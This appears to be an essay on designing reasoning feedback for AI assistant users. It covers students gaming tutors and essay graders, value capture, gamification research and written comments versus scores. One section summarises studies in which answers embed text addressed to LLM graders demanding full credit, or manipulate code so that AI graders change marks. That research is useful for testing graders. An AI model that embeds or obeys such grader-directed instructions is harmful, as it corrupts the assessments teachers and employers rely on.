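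The eight students spent about as much time chatting or staring into space as students who never gamed, so boredom probably doesn't explain their gaming. Baker and colleagues suggest that they either cared more about finishing than learning, or had given up on the steps they found hardest. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* reports that later work linked gaming more strongly to frustration than to general disengagement. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* reports that 10–40% of students sometimes gamed the tutoring systems researchers had studied. If users of AI assistants behave similarly, much of the gaming will come from people who find reasoning difficult, who are the people the feedback is most meant to help.

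Designers of tutoring software responded by delaying hints or removing the final hint, which gave the answer. Baker and colleagues warned that this could start an arms race with students who gamed the software and hinder everyone else. They preferred software that detects gaming as it happens and responds only to the students doing it. They also raised the idea of an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading, but recognized that it would reward students for trying to learn, or at least for "persuading the software" that they were trying.

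### Nonsense essays and lists of keywords

Tutoring software had the right answer to a mathematics problem, but early essay-grading software had to estimate quality from features that a computer could count. The features that one such grader rewarded included length, the number of paragraphs, and long or rare words, according to a piece carried by the National Education Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Colorado.

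Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out to show that the features automated essay graders count have little to do with meaning. His *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that fills incoherent prose with those features. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* reports that one of the program's essays received 5.4 out of 6 from MY Access!, a writing program that shared its scoring technology with the second reader for a business school admissions test. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* reports consistently high scores from other graders too, including e-rater, which the testing company ETS used for one of the two scores on graduate admissions essays.

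Business Insider also mentions a 2012 study that found little difference between human and machine scores across large numbers of essays. Both findings can be true, because the features tracked quality reasonably well when people were trying to write well and stopped tracking it when someone wrote for the grader. Perelman's tests show that candidates could game the grader this way, but not how often they did. ETS researchers later developed a filter to detect such essays. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) found that it could flag the nonsense without harming a large set of good-faith essays, but acknowledged that generated nonsense was "just one type of gaming strategy".

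In 2020 a 12-year-old in Los Angeles got 50% on his first history assignment from Edgenuity, an online learning platform, less than a second after handing it in, according to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*. His mother, Dana Simmons, concluded that no teacher had read it. She looked at the model answers and guessed that the software was searching for keywords. From then on her son wrote two proper sentences followed by a list of likely keywords. For a question about Constantinople's location, his list included "wealth", "caravan", "ship", "India" and "China", according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020). The Independent quotes Simmons as saying that he got 100% on every assignment this way "without learning a thing".

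On some questions, an answer with no keywords got 0% and an answer with at least one got 100%, according to a passage a reader quoted beneath Techdirt's article. In the effort model, display earned far more than three points per unit. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* adds that some students got full marks by copying the question into the answer box. Short answers made up only a small part of the work, and Edgenuity said its algorithm was not supposed to "supplant" teachers' grading, as the education blog Curmudgucation (2020) reports. However, more than 20,000 US schools used the platform, and in the boy's case the algorithm's mark seems to have been the one that counted.

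### Graders built on language models

These graders are now obsolete. Current language models can distinguish an argument from a list of nouns, and the BABEL essays are unlikely to fool them for long, so researchers now study subtler manipulation. *GradingAttack* (2026) describes earlier work in which superficial changes to wrong answers caused BERT and T5, language models from before the chatbot era, to misgrade them, while human graders rarely noticed anything odd. The paper then examines graders built on large language models, which it describes as more complex and relatively little studied.

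Language models used as graders can treat part of an answer as an instruction, which keyword counters could not do. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) tests answers that include text addressed to the grader instead of answering the question. It has the models reason step by step before grading, a common way to make their marks more accurate, and grades each answer five times to reduce the effect of chance. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025) applies several kinds of manipulation to students' computer programs and has six language models mark the results. It measures how often a manipulation changes the mark and by how many points on average. The average change is useful outside programming too. A designer could roughly estimate how many points the appearance of reasoning adds in their own product by inserting the same empty counterargument into a hundred letters and recording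 the average gain.

Few people would hide instructions in a letter to win praise from their own assistant, but such attacks become likely when a teacher or employer relies on the score. Users can also raise their scores without meaning to deceive anyone, by picking up phrases that AI judges overrate, such as "studies show".

Language models have also made it much easier to display the signs of good reasoning. A student in 2020 had to guess the keywords, but the resident can ask a model for a version of her letter with three balanced counterarguments and a modest conclusion, and have it in seconds. Every sentence may be sensible, and a careful human reader might rate the letter highly, but no one could tell from it whether she had thought about the shops. A better grader of texts can't solve this problem, because the text is no longer good evidence of what its sender thought.

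### Value capture

The boy who listed keywords knew he was not learning history, but people can also chase a measure without realizing they are gaming it. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple who skipped the opera on a long European holiday with friends because it did not involve enough steps for their Fitbits. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always available, and they had no comparable measure of what they were missing that evening.

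Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions. A person has values that are rich or still forming. Her surroundings offer a simplified version of them, often a number. That version comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own situation. The definition excludes people who stay in control of how they use a number. One example is someone who counts steps for a few months and changes her target if she doesn't feel better. Another is an applicant who considers a law school's ranking because employers do, but will trade it off against other things she wants.

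Law school rankings show the difference between capture and ordinary incentives. Nguyen, drawing on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, explains that administrators had to pursue higher rankings because donations and applications fell when a school's ranking dropped, but they could still believe in their school's old mission. Most prospective students, by contrast, seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake.

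The effort model assumes that k stays fixed and that the user can always tell reasoning from display. Under value capture, the score comes to matter more to the user, and display starts to look like good reasoning. A resident who adds a stock counterargument she knows is padding is gaming the score. If she sincerely believes it has made her more open-minded, her values have been captured. Telling her not to cheat would then be useless, because she isn't cheating and doesn't think she is.

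The resident might not notice the change even if asked about it. Nguyen describes a form of capture in which people still describe their values as before but judge particular cases by the number. She could still say she wants to know what will happen to the shops, while deciding her letter is finished when it scores 75.

Keeping the score private lowers the stakes, but users may still try to game it. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its creators published it with long warnings about how much it simplified, and no reward depended on it, but governments still came to care a great deal about their rank. Users might ignore a disclaimer under a reasoning score just as easily.

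Nguyen's main objection to value capture is that borrowed values fit badly. Institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere, so they strip out the context that makes a value suit a particular person. The objection applies more clearly to exercise than to reasoning. One person may run for calm and another for speed, but dismissing a relevant survey for no reason is a mistake whoever does it. The objection still has some force for reasoning, because how much thought a question deserves depends on what is at stake for the person asking. A shopkeeper on the main street has reason to study the survey for an evening, unlike a visitor who is merely curious, so a score that treats them alike will be wrong for at least one of them.

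### Why points do less harm in games

In his 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen asks why points that are enjoyable in games can be deadening at work or school. Part of his answer is that players usually want something other than the points. He calls such people striving players in a passage that Henderson quotes in *The games we want to be playing*. They try hard to win because trying hard is fun, and they stop caring about winning when the game ends.

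The setting of a game also protects its players. In Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), Nguyen says that players can choose among many games with different scoring systems, and that in most games, professional sport excepted, the points aren't connected to anything outside the game. The University of Utah's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026) reports that he said the trouble starts when scores stop being temporary and voluntary. On Science Friday he also describes a pastor whose church kept a leaderboard of baptisms. The pastor found himself writing livelier sermons to attract more people and paying less attention to his congregation's spiritual growth.

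An evening in which friends compete to find the best objection to each other's views would be a game in Nguyen's sense. Someone could argue a silly position and lose badly without harm. A score beside every conversation with an assistant is different, even if it uses the same points, because the user came to get something done and will see the number again tomorrow. A running total, like the streak counts that the programming site GitHub used to display, is even harder to put aside.

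### The case for a simple measure

Still, a simple target can help, because people often can't act on a value as vague as "reason well". Nguyen accepts much of this argument. A beginner may not know what counts as an objection, let alone how hard to look for one, and "find one objection before you send this" gives her something definite to do. New rock climbers typically start by working up the standard difficulty grades, and Nguyen says that some of them flourish that way. The grades made him miserable, and he enjoyed climbing again only when he began to aim for graceful movement instead. In an interview with Mounk, *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, he says that chasing a number can be very good for some people for a while, provided they then ask whether it is still the right target.

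The effort model can include this benefit. Suppose each unit of effort spent on display adds 0.4 to quality, because even a counterargument written for points takes a little thought. Without a score, a beginner would put only 3 units of effort into reasoning. With one, she puts all 10 units into display, and her quality rises from 3 to 4. An experienced user who would have put all 10 units into reasoning, but switches to display for the sake of the score, drops from 10 to 4. An average across all users could easily hide both the gain and the loss.

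This supports giving beginners a simple target and taking it away later. It gives less support to a permanent score, partly because the user has to notice when the target has stopped helping. A runner can feel that her knees are sore. In Science Friday's interview, Nguyen says he realized from his boredom and despair that he was chasing the wrong things in philosophy. Someone whose reasoning score keeps rising may notice nothing wrong, since she will probably feel that her thinking is improving. To find out that it isn't, she would have to examine the evidence about her own reasoning, which is the skill she was using the score to learn.

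## Deciding whether to use points, badges, streaks or counts

A score can do harm even if nobody games it, because it may change why people think a question through. Experiments on rewards and self-tracking suggest that points, badges, streaks and counts usually get people to do more of whatever a product tracks, at least for a while. But people may also enjoy the activity less, and do less of it once the tracking stops. Those drawbacks outweigh the extra activity when the goal is better reasoning, since doing more often doesn't improve it. A designer should therefore leave them out by default and add one only for a narrow purpose, preferably with an end date. The evidence is mixed, though, and many classroom studies have found that game-like rewards raise motivation.

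### What rewards do to interest in a task

In the experiments that started this research, adults solved puzzles or wrote newspaper headlines, and nursery school children drew pictures. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* explains that the researchers chose tasks people already did willingly, rewarded some participants and then withdrew the reward. Those participants then did less of the task than participants who had never been rewarded.

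*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of how rewards affect people's interest in a task. Some studies measured how long people kept at the task when left alone with it, and some used people's own reports of how interesting they found it. The meta-analysis gives each effect as d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations. A negative d means the rewarded group showed less interest.

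| What people received | Effect on free choice | Effect on reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Reward for finishing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Reward for doing it well | −0.28 | Not significant |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |

If the time people choose to spend on a task follows a bell curve, a d of −0.40 means the average rewarded person spends less time on it than about 66% of the unrewarded group. The effect is moderate, and many rewarded people would still show more interest than many unrewarded ones.

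An assistant could offer each kind of reward: ten points whenever the resident asks for a counterargument, a badge for completing a weekly review of her arguments, or a different badge for an argument it rates above 75. Rewards just for working on a task, like the points for asking, did the most harm on average, even though they look the most harmless because anyone can earn them. One explanation, from cognitive evaluation theory, is that a reward for doing well puts pressure on people but is also a sign that they are competent, which makes up for some of the harm.

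Positive feedback has the same advantage without promising anything in return. It raised interest on both measures, although it helped children less than college students. The experimenters mostly told people that they had done well, so the result supports praise in words, such as telling the resident that she dealt with an objection thoroughly. It is much weaker evidence about how she would take a comment that she had set the survey aside.

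Researchers disagree about how much rewards harm intrinsic motivation. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, defended their 1994 meta-analysis of about 100 studies, which had found harm only in a narrow set of conditions that a teacher could easily avoid. The harm occurred mainly when people expected a tangible reward, such as money or a prize, just for doing the task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed. When Cameron answered with a new meta-analysis, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, objected that she had given few details of it and had apparently repeated her earlier errors.

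The two sides disagreed partly about which experiments to average. Rewards can't reduce people's interest in a task they already find dull, so including dull tasks in the average makes rewards look safer. The two sides also disagreed about how many categories of reward to use. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effects of reward strategies in gamified learning on academic performance* that Cameron's group replaced four categories with seven, which separated rewards for reaching a set score from rewards for beating other people. Both sides found that praise tends to help and that promising people a reward just for doing a task can hurt, so designers can rely most on those findings.

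The timing of a reward may matter too. *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* describes research by Woolley and colleagues in which people who got an extra reward straight after a task became more interested in it than people who had to wait for the reward or got none. Points in an app arrive immediately, so harm isn't certain.

A later review of four decades of research is more relevant to reasoning, because it separates how much people do from how well they do it. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) found that intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted the quantity. These are mostly correlations, but they suggest that points would be more likely to get the resident to open five surveys than to read one properly.

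None of these experiments tested points for reasoning. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* notes that nearly all the studies behind the undermining effect used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, often with young children. The harmful rewards were usually things people could keep or spend. Points are worth less, so they may put less pressure on people, but they can also appear after every message for years, unlike the rewards in the experiments.

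### Why studies of gamified classes disagree

Gamification means adding game elements such as points, badges and leaderboards to other activities. On average, it seems to increase students' interest, although the reward experiments might lead one to expect the opposite. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* (2025) combined 31 experimental studies in schools and found that intrinsic motivation rose by g = 0.638, where g is a version of d corrected for small samples. With an effect of that size, the average student in a gamified class would be more motivated than about 74% of students in an ordinary one.

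The same meta-analysis found a gain of 0.713 in extrinsic motivation, which means doing something for a separate benefit such as a prize. The margins of error are too wide to support its conclusion that gamification affects extrinsic motivation more than intrinsic motivation. They run from 0.15 to 1.28 for extrinsic motivation and from 0.24 to 1.04 for intrinsic.

*Gamification in asynchronous online learning* (Treve, 2026) found similar benefits in courses that students take online in their own time. Across 28 studies, motivation rose by 0.52 and achievement by 0.41. Bai and colleagues cite three earlier meta-analyses in which gamification improved learning by 0.49 to 0.56.

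Hanus and Fox (2015), in *Assessing the effects of gamification in the classroom*, surveyed students four times over a 16-week semester in two university courses with the same curriculum, one of which had a leaderboard and badges. Students in that course became less motivated and less satisfied over time than students in the other. They also did worse in the final exam, and their lower intrinsic motivation statistically accounted for the difference. But with only two courses to compare, something else about the classes may have contributed.

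The length of the studies probably explains part of the conflict. Bai and colleagues describe a 2024 meta-analysis of 35 gamified classroom interventions, which raised intrinsic motivation by 0.26 on average and by 0.63 with certain combinations of rewards. Interventions of one to three months showed a gain of about 0.61, while those longer than a semester showed no gain or even a slight loss. Novelty is a likely reason, since a leaderboard is more exciting in its first week than in its fifteenth. Hanus and Fox kept measuring long enough for that excitement to fade. A company that tests badges for three weeks may therefore be measuring how much people like something new.

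Age also matters. In the 2025 school study, the overall gain in motivation was 1.015 for secondary students, 0.821 for high school students and 0.309 for primary students. Treve found that school students gained more than university students, and Hanus and Fox studied university students. Most users of a general AI assistant are adults who chose to open it, so the largest gains were measured in people unlike them.

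Most of these studies measured motivation by questionnaire, and no study in the 2024 meta-analysis recorded what students chose to do when left alone. In the reward experiments, a reward for working on the task lowered free choice by 0.40 but reported interest by only 0.15, so questionnaires may miss much of the harm. The use of questionnaires can't explain the whole conflict, though, because Hanus and Fox used them too and found a loss of motivation.

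The studies also group very different elements under one name. Treve found that a story helped significantly more than points, badges or leaderboards did. A leaderboard is good news mainly for people near the top, while everyone can earn a badge. When a class adds several elements at once, a designer can't tell from the average result which one helped. Bai and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of tangible rewards in gamified classes, but only two studies compared gamified classes with and without such rewards. Of the 691 papers they read in full, they excluded 193 that had no comparison group.

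Finally, the studies differ in when they measure motivation. The reward experiments measured it after the rewards had stopped, whereas classroom studies typically measure it during the course, while students are still earning points. Both kinds of finding could be true of the same product. Suppose a points scheme gets people to check 20% more claims than usual for four weeks, and after it ends they check 10% fewer than they would have without it. A test in week four would show a clear success. If the drop lasted eight weeks, it would cancel the whole gain.

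### Activity done for a streak

The programming site GitHub used to show two counters on each user's public profile, one for the current streak of days with a contribution and one for the longest streak. In May 2016 GitHub removed both without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) treated the removal as a natural experiment and compared the activity of 433,138 developers before and after it.

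Long streaks became much rarer after GitHub removed its streak counters. Moldon and colleagues compared streaks that began on Mondays in the first ten weeks of 2016, when the counters were still there, with streaks that began on Mondays in the same weeks of 2017. Among streaks that lasted at least two weeks, the share that went on past 100 days fell from 4.4% to 2.0%. Only the display had changed, and developers could still contribute every day.

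The counters also seem to have encouraged token work. During streaks of 60 days or more, developers made exactly one contribution on 36% of days in the year before the change and on 32% in the year after. Late in long streaks, when developers had most to lose, the share fell from over 40% before the change to about 36% after it. Moldon and colleagues suspect that contributions made to save a streak were of little use, but they did not measure quality, and a single contribution might take a full day's work.

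Some of the other changes were tiny. The share of contributions made at weekends fell from 21.88% to 21.79% among all developers, and from 24.33% to 23.99% among those with streaks of at least 20 days. Developers with streaks of more than 200 days did not react immediately. These results may understate the counters' influence, because GitHub kept a coloured calendar of each user's activity, which still showed any gap. Even so, the results don't show that most developers were working for the counter.

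Other people's counters may also have influenced developers. Before the change, 38.6% of developers who had managed an eight-day streak had a mutual contact who had also managed one. A year later the figure was 26.5%. Moldon and colleagues conclude that developers had been copying their friends' streaks, but the later figure covers only the year after the change, so it would probably have been lower anyway. A measure that adjusts for how common streaks were shows no drop for eight-day streaks (0.089 before and 0.091 after), but it fell from 0.045 to 0.021 for 32-day streaks. Friends may therefore have mattered mainly to people with long streaks.

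More than 1,600 of the developers had joined a challenge to write code for 100 days in a row. Some gave up as soon as the counters disappeared. Others still reached 100 days without them, perhaps with the help of the challenge's own journal, and many of these stopped before day 105. The fixed end seems to have let them treat the streak as finished. GitHub's counter had no end, so each extra day gave a user more to lose by stopping.

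Breaking a streak can also discourage people from continuing an activity. Silverman and Barasch (2023), in *On or Off Track*, ran seven studies in which people saw logs of their own behaviour. People were more likely to continue an activity when the log showed an unbroken streak than a broken one, even if they had done the same amount. Many treated keeping the streak as a goal in itself. A break discouraged people more when they blamed themselves for it, and less when they could repair the streak.

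A daily streak has another fault when it tracks reasoning, because some days give users little to reason about. The resident may have a hard question about the main street on Monday and nothing worth arguing about on Tuesday. If the assistant counted days on which she "considered another view", she would have to invent a disagreement on Tuesday or lose her streak. Letting her repair the streak would make losing it less discouraging, but she would still be thinking about the counter.

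Activity will probably fall when designers remove a streak counter from an existing product. This would not show that users had begun to reason worse, since some of the lost activity may have been token contributions made only to keep a streak going.

### Counting an activity that people enjoy

GitHub's counters were public, and a streak could help persuade an employer that a programmer was committed. A count that only the user sees has no such value, but it can still change how an activity feels. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments by Jordan Etkin, a professor at the school, in which people coloured shapes, walked or read, with no reward for doing more.

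In the colouring experiment, 105 students spent ten minutes filling in simple shapes. Some heard how many they had completed as they went along. They coloured more shapes than the others but enjoyed it less, and their colouring was less creative. Creativity is the closest any of the six experiments came to measuring quality, so this result matters more to a designer of reasoning feedback than the extra shapes.

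Etkin then had 95 students record their thoughts about walking over a day. She offered one group a pedometer and asked them to check it regularly. All but four accepted. The others wore a pedometer with its display taped shut, and thought they were testing how comfortable it was. The students who could see their step counts walked farther and enjoyed walking less. In a version with 100 people, Etkin told some of those with a visible display to look only if they wanted to, and 71% of them later said they had checked regularly. Again, people who could see their step counts walked farther and enjoyed it less. They also said walking felt more like work, and they were less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

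Nearly everyone accepted the pedometer, and most people who had permission to ignore the count looked at it anyway. These results weaken the common defence of optional features that anyone who dislikes a number can ignore it. Someone who turns on a count of her counterarguments is presumably curious about it, but it may not do her good.

Whether counting makes an activity less enjoyable can depend on how people think of the activity. In one reading experiment, Etkin asked 310 people to read for eight minutes and showed some of them how many pages they had read. Beforehand, one group read a description of reading as fun, another read that it was useful and educational, and a third got no description. The page count made reading feel more like work and reduced enjoyment, except among people who had read that it was useful, because they already thought of reading as something like work.

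In another experiment, 236 people read for eight minutes and then for two more with no page count. Those who had seen a count during the eight minutes read less in the final two than those who hadn't. To test whether any distraction would have the same effect as a count, Etkin had some participants keep an eight-digit number in mind while reading. They read less during the eight minutes but enjoyed it just as much, so the drop in enjoyment with a count seems to come from attention to output, not from distraction alone.

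The last experiment made the count optional again. Half of the 66 participants could see how much they had read by moving the cursor to a corner of the screen. Those who could see the count read more pages in eight minutes than the others, but were less likely to continue when Etkin gave everyone the chance.

The useful-reading result is the best argument for counts in a reasoning product. If the resident already regards checking the survey as work worth doing, a count may not reduce her enjoyment, because there was little to reduce. But Etkin showed only that describing reading as useful protected enjoyment, not that people would keep reading after the count was removed. The description also didn't make the number of pages a better measure of what people learned. And some people enjoy arguing about their town, so a count could reduce the enjoyment that keeps them thinking about it.

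### A rule for each element

Steps and pages are easy to count, and within limits more of them is better. Someone who walks farther gets more exercise, but reasoning has no comparable unit. A resident who asks for six counterarguments may have thought less than one who asks for a single good one and spends an hour on it. By Baron's standard, more searching isn't always worth the effort, so extra output may have no value.

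It is less clear whether scoring users' reasoning would do the same harm. The harm may be smaller, because much careful reasoning is already a chore, or larger, because users care more about being sensible than about colouring shapes. Etkin's experiments lasted between eight minutes and a day, and we can't infer from her results or GitHub's what a year of reasoning scores would do.

The rules below err towards leaving these features out, because it is easier to add one later than to remove one that users have grown attached to.

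| Element | Default | Possible exception | Where the inference is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | None for habits of reasoning | Accuracy of forecasts with known outcomes | Reward experiments mostly used prizes and simple tasks |
| Badges | None | A few weeks of practice for beginners | Classroom gains come largely from school students' questionnaires |
| Streaks | None | A goal the user sets, with a last day | GitHub's streaks were public and could help a career |
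| Leaderboards | None | A game that friends choose to play | Class rankings compare people on the same work |
| Running counts | Hidden | A specific count the user asks for, for a limited time | Steps and pages have natural units |

The case for points is strongest when the designer wants accuracy and someone can check it. *Monitoring-Based Rewards Enhance Both Learning Performance and Metacognitive Monitoring Accuracy* examines rewards for people who correctly judge how well they have learned something. According to its title, these rewards improved both the judgements and the learning. To earn more, a learner has to judge her own knowledge more accurately, which is what the designer wants. Points can also suit forecasts with known outcomes if the scoring method rewards honest probabilities, although the results usually take much longer to arrive. The same case can't be made for awarding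 points for asking questions or mentioning the other side, because those acts are easy to imitate and may have no value on a given day.

Badges are tempting because they seem more like praise than payment. The harm in the 1999 meta-analysis came from expected rewards, so a surprise badge might be safe, but by the third badge users will expect a fourth and start to wonder how to get it. A few badges could give beginners a simple target, provided that they disappear before the novelty wears off. For an experienced user, a sentence of feedback can replace the badge and specify what she did well.

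There is some evidence for leaderboards. Bai and colleagues found that academic results were better in gamified classes where students earned rewards for outperforming others and the rewards didn't affect their grades, though they caution that there were few studies. Those students were also doing the same coursework, whereas users of an assistant argue about different questions, some much easier than others. A leaderboard would be fairer among friends who debate the same motion for an evening.

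Streaks need the strictest rule, because breaking one discourages people and the counter becomes more compelling the longer it runs. A user who wants regular practice can plan to examine one of her opinions each week until the council votes. If she asks for reminders, the assistant can send them without showing how many weeks she has completed or marking the ones she missed.

A running total is different from a number in a comment about one piece of work. If the resident reads "You have considered 47 counterarguments", she may try to reach 50, and the total doesn't show whether any of the 47 were worth considering. "Your letter answers one of the three objections you listed" also contains numbers, but she can check them by rereading the letter. Once she has answered the other two objections, or decided that they don't deserve an answer, there is nothing left to increase.

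## Writing comments and questions about a piece of reasoning

Even without a score, a written comment can feel like a grade, and in many experiments people did worse after feedback than without it. Comments have tended to help when they kept people's attention on the task and told them something they could use. For an argument, that usually means describing something the user can check in her own text, then asking about what can't be determined from it. Praise needs as much care as criticism, because AI assistants tend to agree with their users too readily.

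### Why feedback can make people do worse

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 effect sizes (23,663 observations) from studies in which people received feedback on how they were doing on a task. Feedback improved performance by a moderate 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative, and chance differences between samples could not explain them.

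In a later summary of the work, Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that praise helps and criticism hurts. News of success and failure had similar effects on average. They explain the effects of feedback by where it directs a person's attention, which may be to the details of doing the task, to how hard she is trying, or to herself. Feedback helped less as attention moved away from the task and towards the self.

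If the assistant tells the resident that her letter leaves out the survey, she will probably think about the survey. If it tells her that she reasons less fairly than most users, she may wonder whether that is true, who the other users are and whether to turn the feature off, none of which helps her work out what will happen to the shops. A compliment such as "You're a very fair-minded thinker" can distract her in the same way. Kluger and DeNisi called their theory preliminary and tested it by comparing studies that also differed in other respects, so it is less well supported than the finding that feedback often backfires.

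More recent research supports giving people useful detail. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies of feedback to students and found an average effect size of 0.48. The effect size was 0.99 for feedback rich in information, compared with 0.24 for simple rewards and punishments. CEBMa, the Center for Evidence-Based Management, cites a higher average of 0.73 from a review of 23 meta-analyses, but warns that effects vary widely with the circumstances. We can't use these averages to predict the effect of a comment on an argument about a high street, partly because many of the tasks studied had right answers.

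### Comments, grades and both together

A designer may want to show a score beside a comment without losing the comment's benefits. Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, tested that combination on Israeli pupils aged about 11 or 12. She randomly assigned twelve classes to receive comments, grades or both, and analysed the results of 132 pupils whose school marks were in the top or bottom quarter of their class.

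In each of three sessions, the pupils made words from a set of letters and came up with ideas, such as unusual uses for an object. Two days after the first session, they got their work back with feedback, then did new tasks expecting more feedback of the same kind. Three hours later, they received feedback on these and did a final set, which they knew nobody would evaluate.

Each comment was a single sentence. A pupil might read that she had thought of quite a few correct words and that it might be possible to think of more long ones. The grades ran from 40 to 99 and showed pupils how they had done relative to their classmates. On the word task, a short word earned one point and a long word two, and the average scores changed as follows:

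| What pupils received | High achievers, first session | High achievers, last session | Low achievers, first session | Low achievers, last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 18.8 | 24.3 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Grades | 19.6 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Grades and comments | 19.6 | 11.8 | 9.6 | 5.8 |

Only the pupils who received comments without grades improved. They also did best on the task that called for ideas, where pupils with grades did equally badly whether or not they also received comments. Interest followed a similar pattern, except that high achievers who received grades stayed interested, but only as long as they expected another grade. Users who score well may likewise be enthusiastic about a reasoning score as long as they keep getting one, and a product team that listens mainly to them could easily miss the harm.

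Pupils who received both a grade and comments did worse on the word task than those who received only a grade, even though they had the same advice as the pupils who received only comments. This suggests that comments alone didn't work simply by telling pupils how to earn more points. Butler argues that a grade makes pupils think about how able they are compared with others, and that a comment beside it can't undo that. She had expected the combination to be about as harmful as a grade alone, so her theory doesn't explain why it was worse.

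Her result is a good reason not to print "62 out of 100" above a careful comment, but it isn't conclusive. With only four classes in each group, differences between teachers or classes may have affected the averages. The grades compared each child with classmates, and a private score without a comparison might do less damage. The task was also making words, which isn't much like weighing evidence.

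In an earlier experiment, *Task-Involving and Ego-Involving Properties of Evaluation* (1987), Butler gave 200 pupils individual comments, grades, standard praise or no feedback. Comments again produced the most interest and the best work, while praise, like grades, turned pupils' attention to their own ability. In *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation* (1989), Ryan and Deci called the data very interesting but objected that Butler had overlooked relevant studies and misrepresented their theory of motivation. Their objection mainly concerns why comments work better than grades, so a designer can act on the finding without resolving the dispute.

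### A comment tested against points

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues compared written comments with points among people using an AI assistant. Their final sample was 704 UK adults who practised fractions online. Each person worked through ten problems, saw the correct answer after each one, and then took a six-problem test without help.

The researchers randomly divided people into five groups. One practised without AI. The other four had an assistant that gave hints by default and a full answer only when explicitly asked. Of these four, one had only the assistant, one also received comments, one also had a special points scheme, and one had both.

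The comments appeared after each practice problem. A language model wrote them from a record of what the person had asked the assistant, under three headings:

- "How you used the assistant" described what the person had asked for and, for example, whether they had written anything down first.
- "What that meant for your practice" explained which parts of the work they had practised. Someone who asked for a full answer had practised reading a solution, which is different from producing one.
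- "Something to notice" raised a point only they could judge, such as whether they could have named the first step themselves.

The same screen had a bar chart titled "Where this item's working ended up", which placed the problem on a four-step scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant".

Under the points scheme, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked the assistant for no help or only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. Everyone else got 10 points for any correct answer, however much help they had asked for.

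| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Comments | 13% | 67% |
| Points scheme | 15% | 58% |
| Comments and points scheme | 10% | 64% |

Comments multiplied the odds that someone would ask for a full answer by 0.47 and the odds of a correct answer on the test by 1.51. These ratios sound larger than the differences in the table. On average, comments cut requests for full answers by about 5 percentage points and raised test scores by about 5 points, or roughly a third of one problem.

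About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer whether they had comments (38%) or only the assistant (39%). But after asking for a full answer, people with comments asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without them. The comments may have interrupted a habit people hadn't noticed they were forming.

The points scheme had no reliable effect on requests for full answers (odds ratio 0.66) or on test results (0.76), but it did reduce the odds that someone would ask for any help on a problem (0.39). Maier and colleagues suggest that the scheme gave people a reason to use the assistant less without helping them judge which help was worth having. One participant asked for a nudge in the right direction "so i easily earn 5 points", although a hint would have left all 10 points available. A reasoning product that took away points for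 relying on AI could similarly discourage the resident from asking for the best argument against her letter.

The evidence for comments is encouraging but fragile. The researchers had planned in advance to use one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would have put both results just outside the usual threshold for significance, at about p = 0.05 for full answers and p = 0.06 for test results. The margins of error are wide. The odds ratio, where 1.00 means no effect, could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.22 to 1.00 for full answers and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test results. People who received comments did about as well on the test as people who had practised without AI, so the comments may at best have prevented a loss. Even that is uncertain, because the group with only the assistant did not do significantly worse than the group without AI.

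The test came straight after the practice, and the design can't separate the effects of the message's three parts from each other or from the effect of the bar chart. Because the chart ranked each problem on a scale, the study didn't test words alone. Fractions also differ from contested questions. Someone learning fractions needs to practise the steps, so asking for the answer usually defeats the purpose. The resident is trying to find out what will happen to the shops, and asking the assistant for evidence may be a sensible way to do that.

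The instructions that Maier and colleagues gave the model are useful to anyone writing comments, although the experiment didn't test them separately. The model had to describe what people did ("You asked for the full solution on four of the last five"), not what they were like ("You tend to give up quickly"). It could not praise, blame, compare, or say whether an answer was right. It had to avoid words such as "just", "only" and "still", because they imply a verdict. Each comment also had to fit the particular problem and not repeat earlier ones, because people soon stop reading a message that is always the same.

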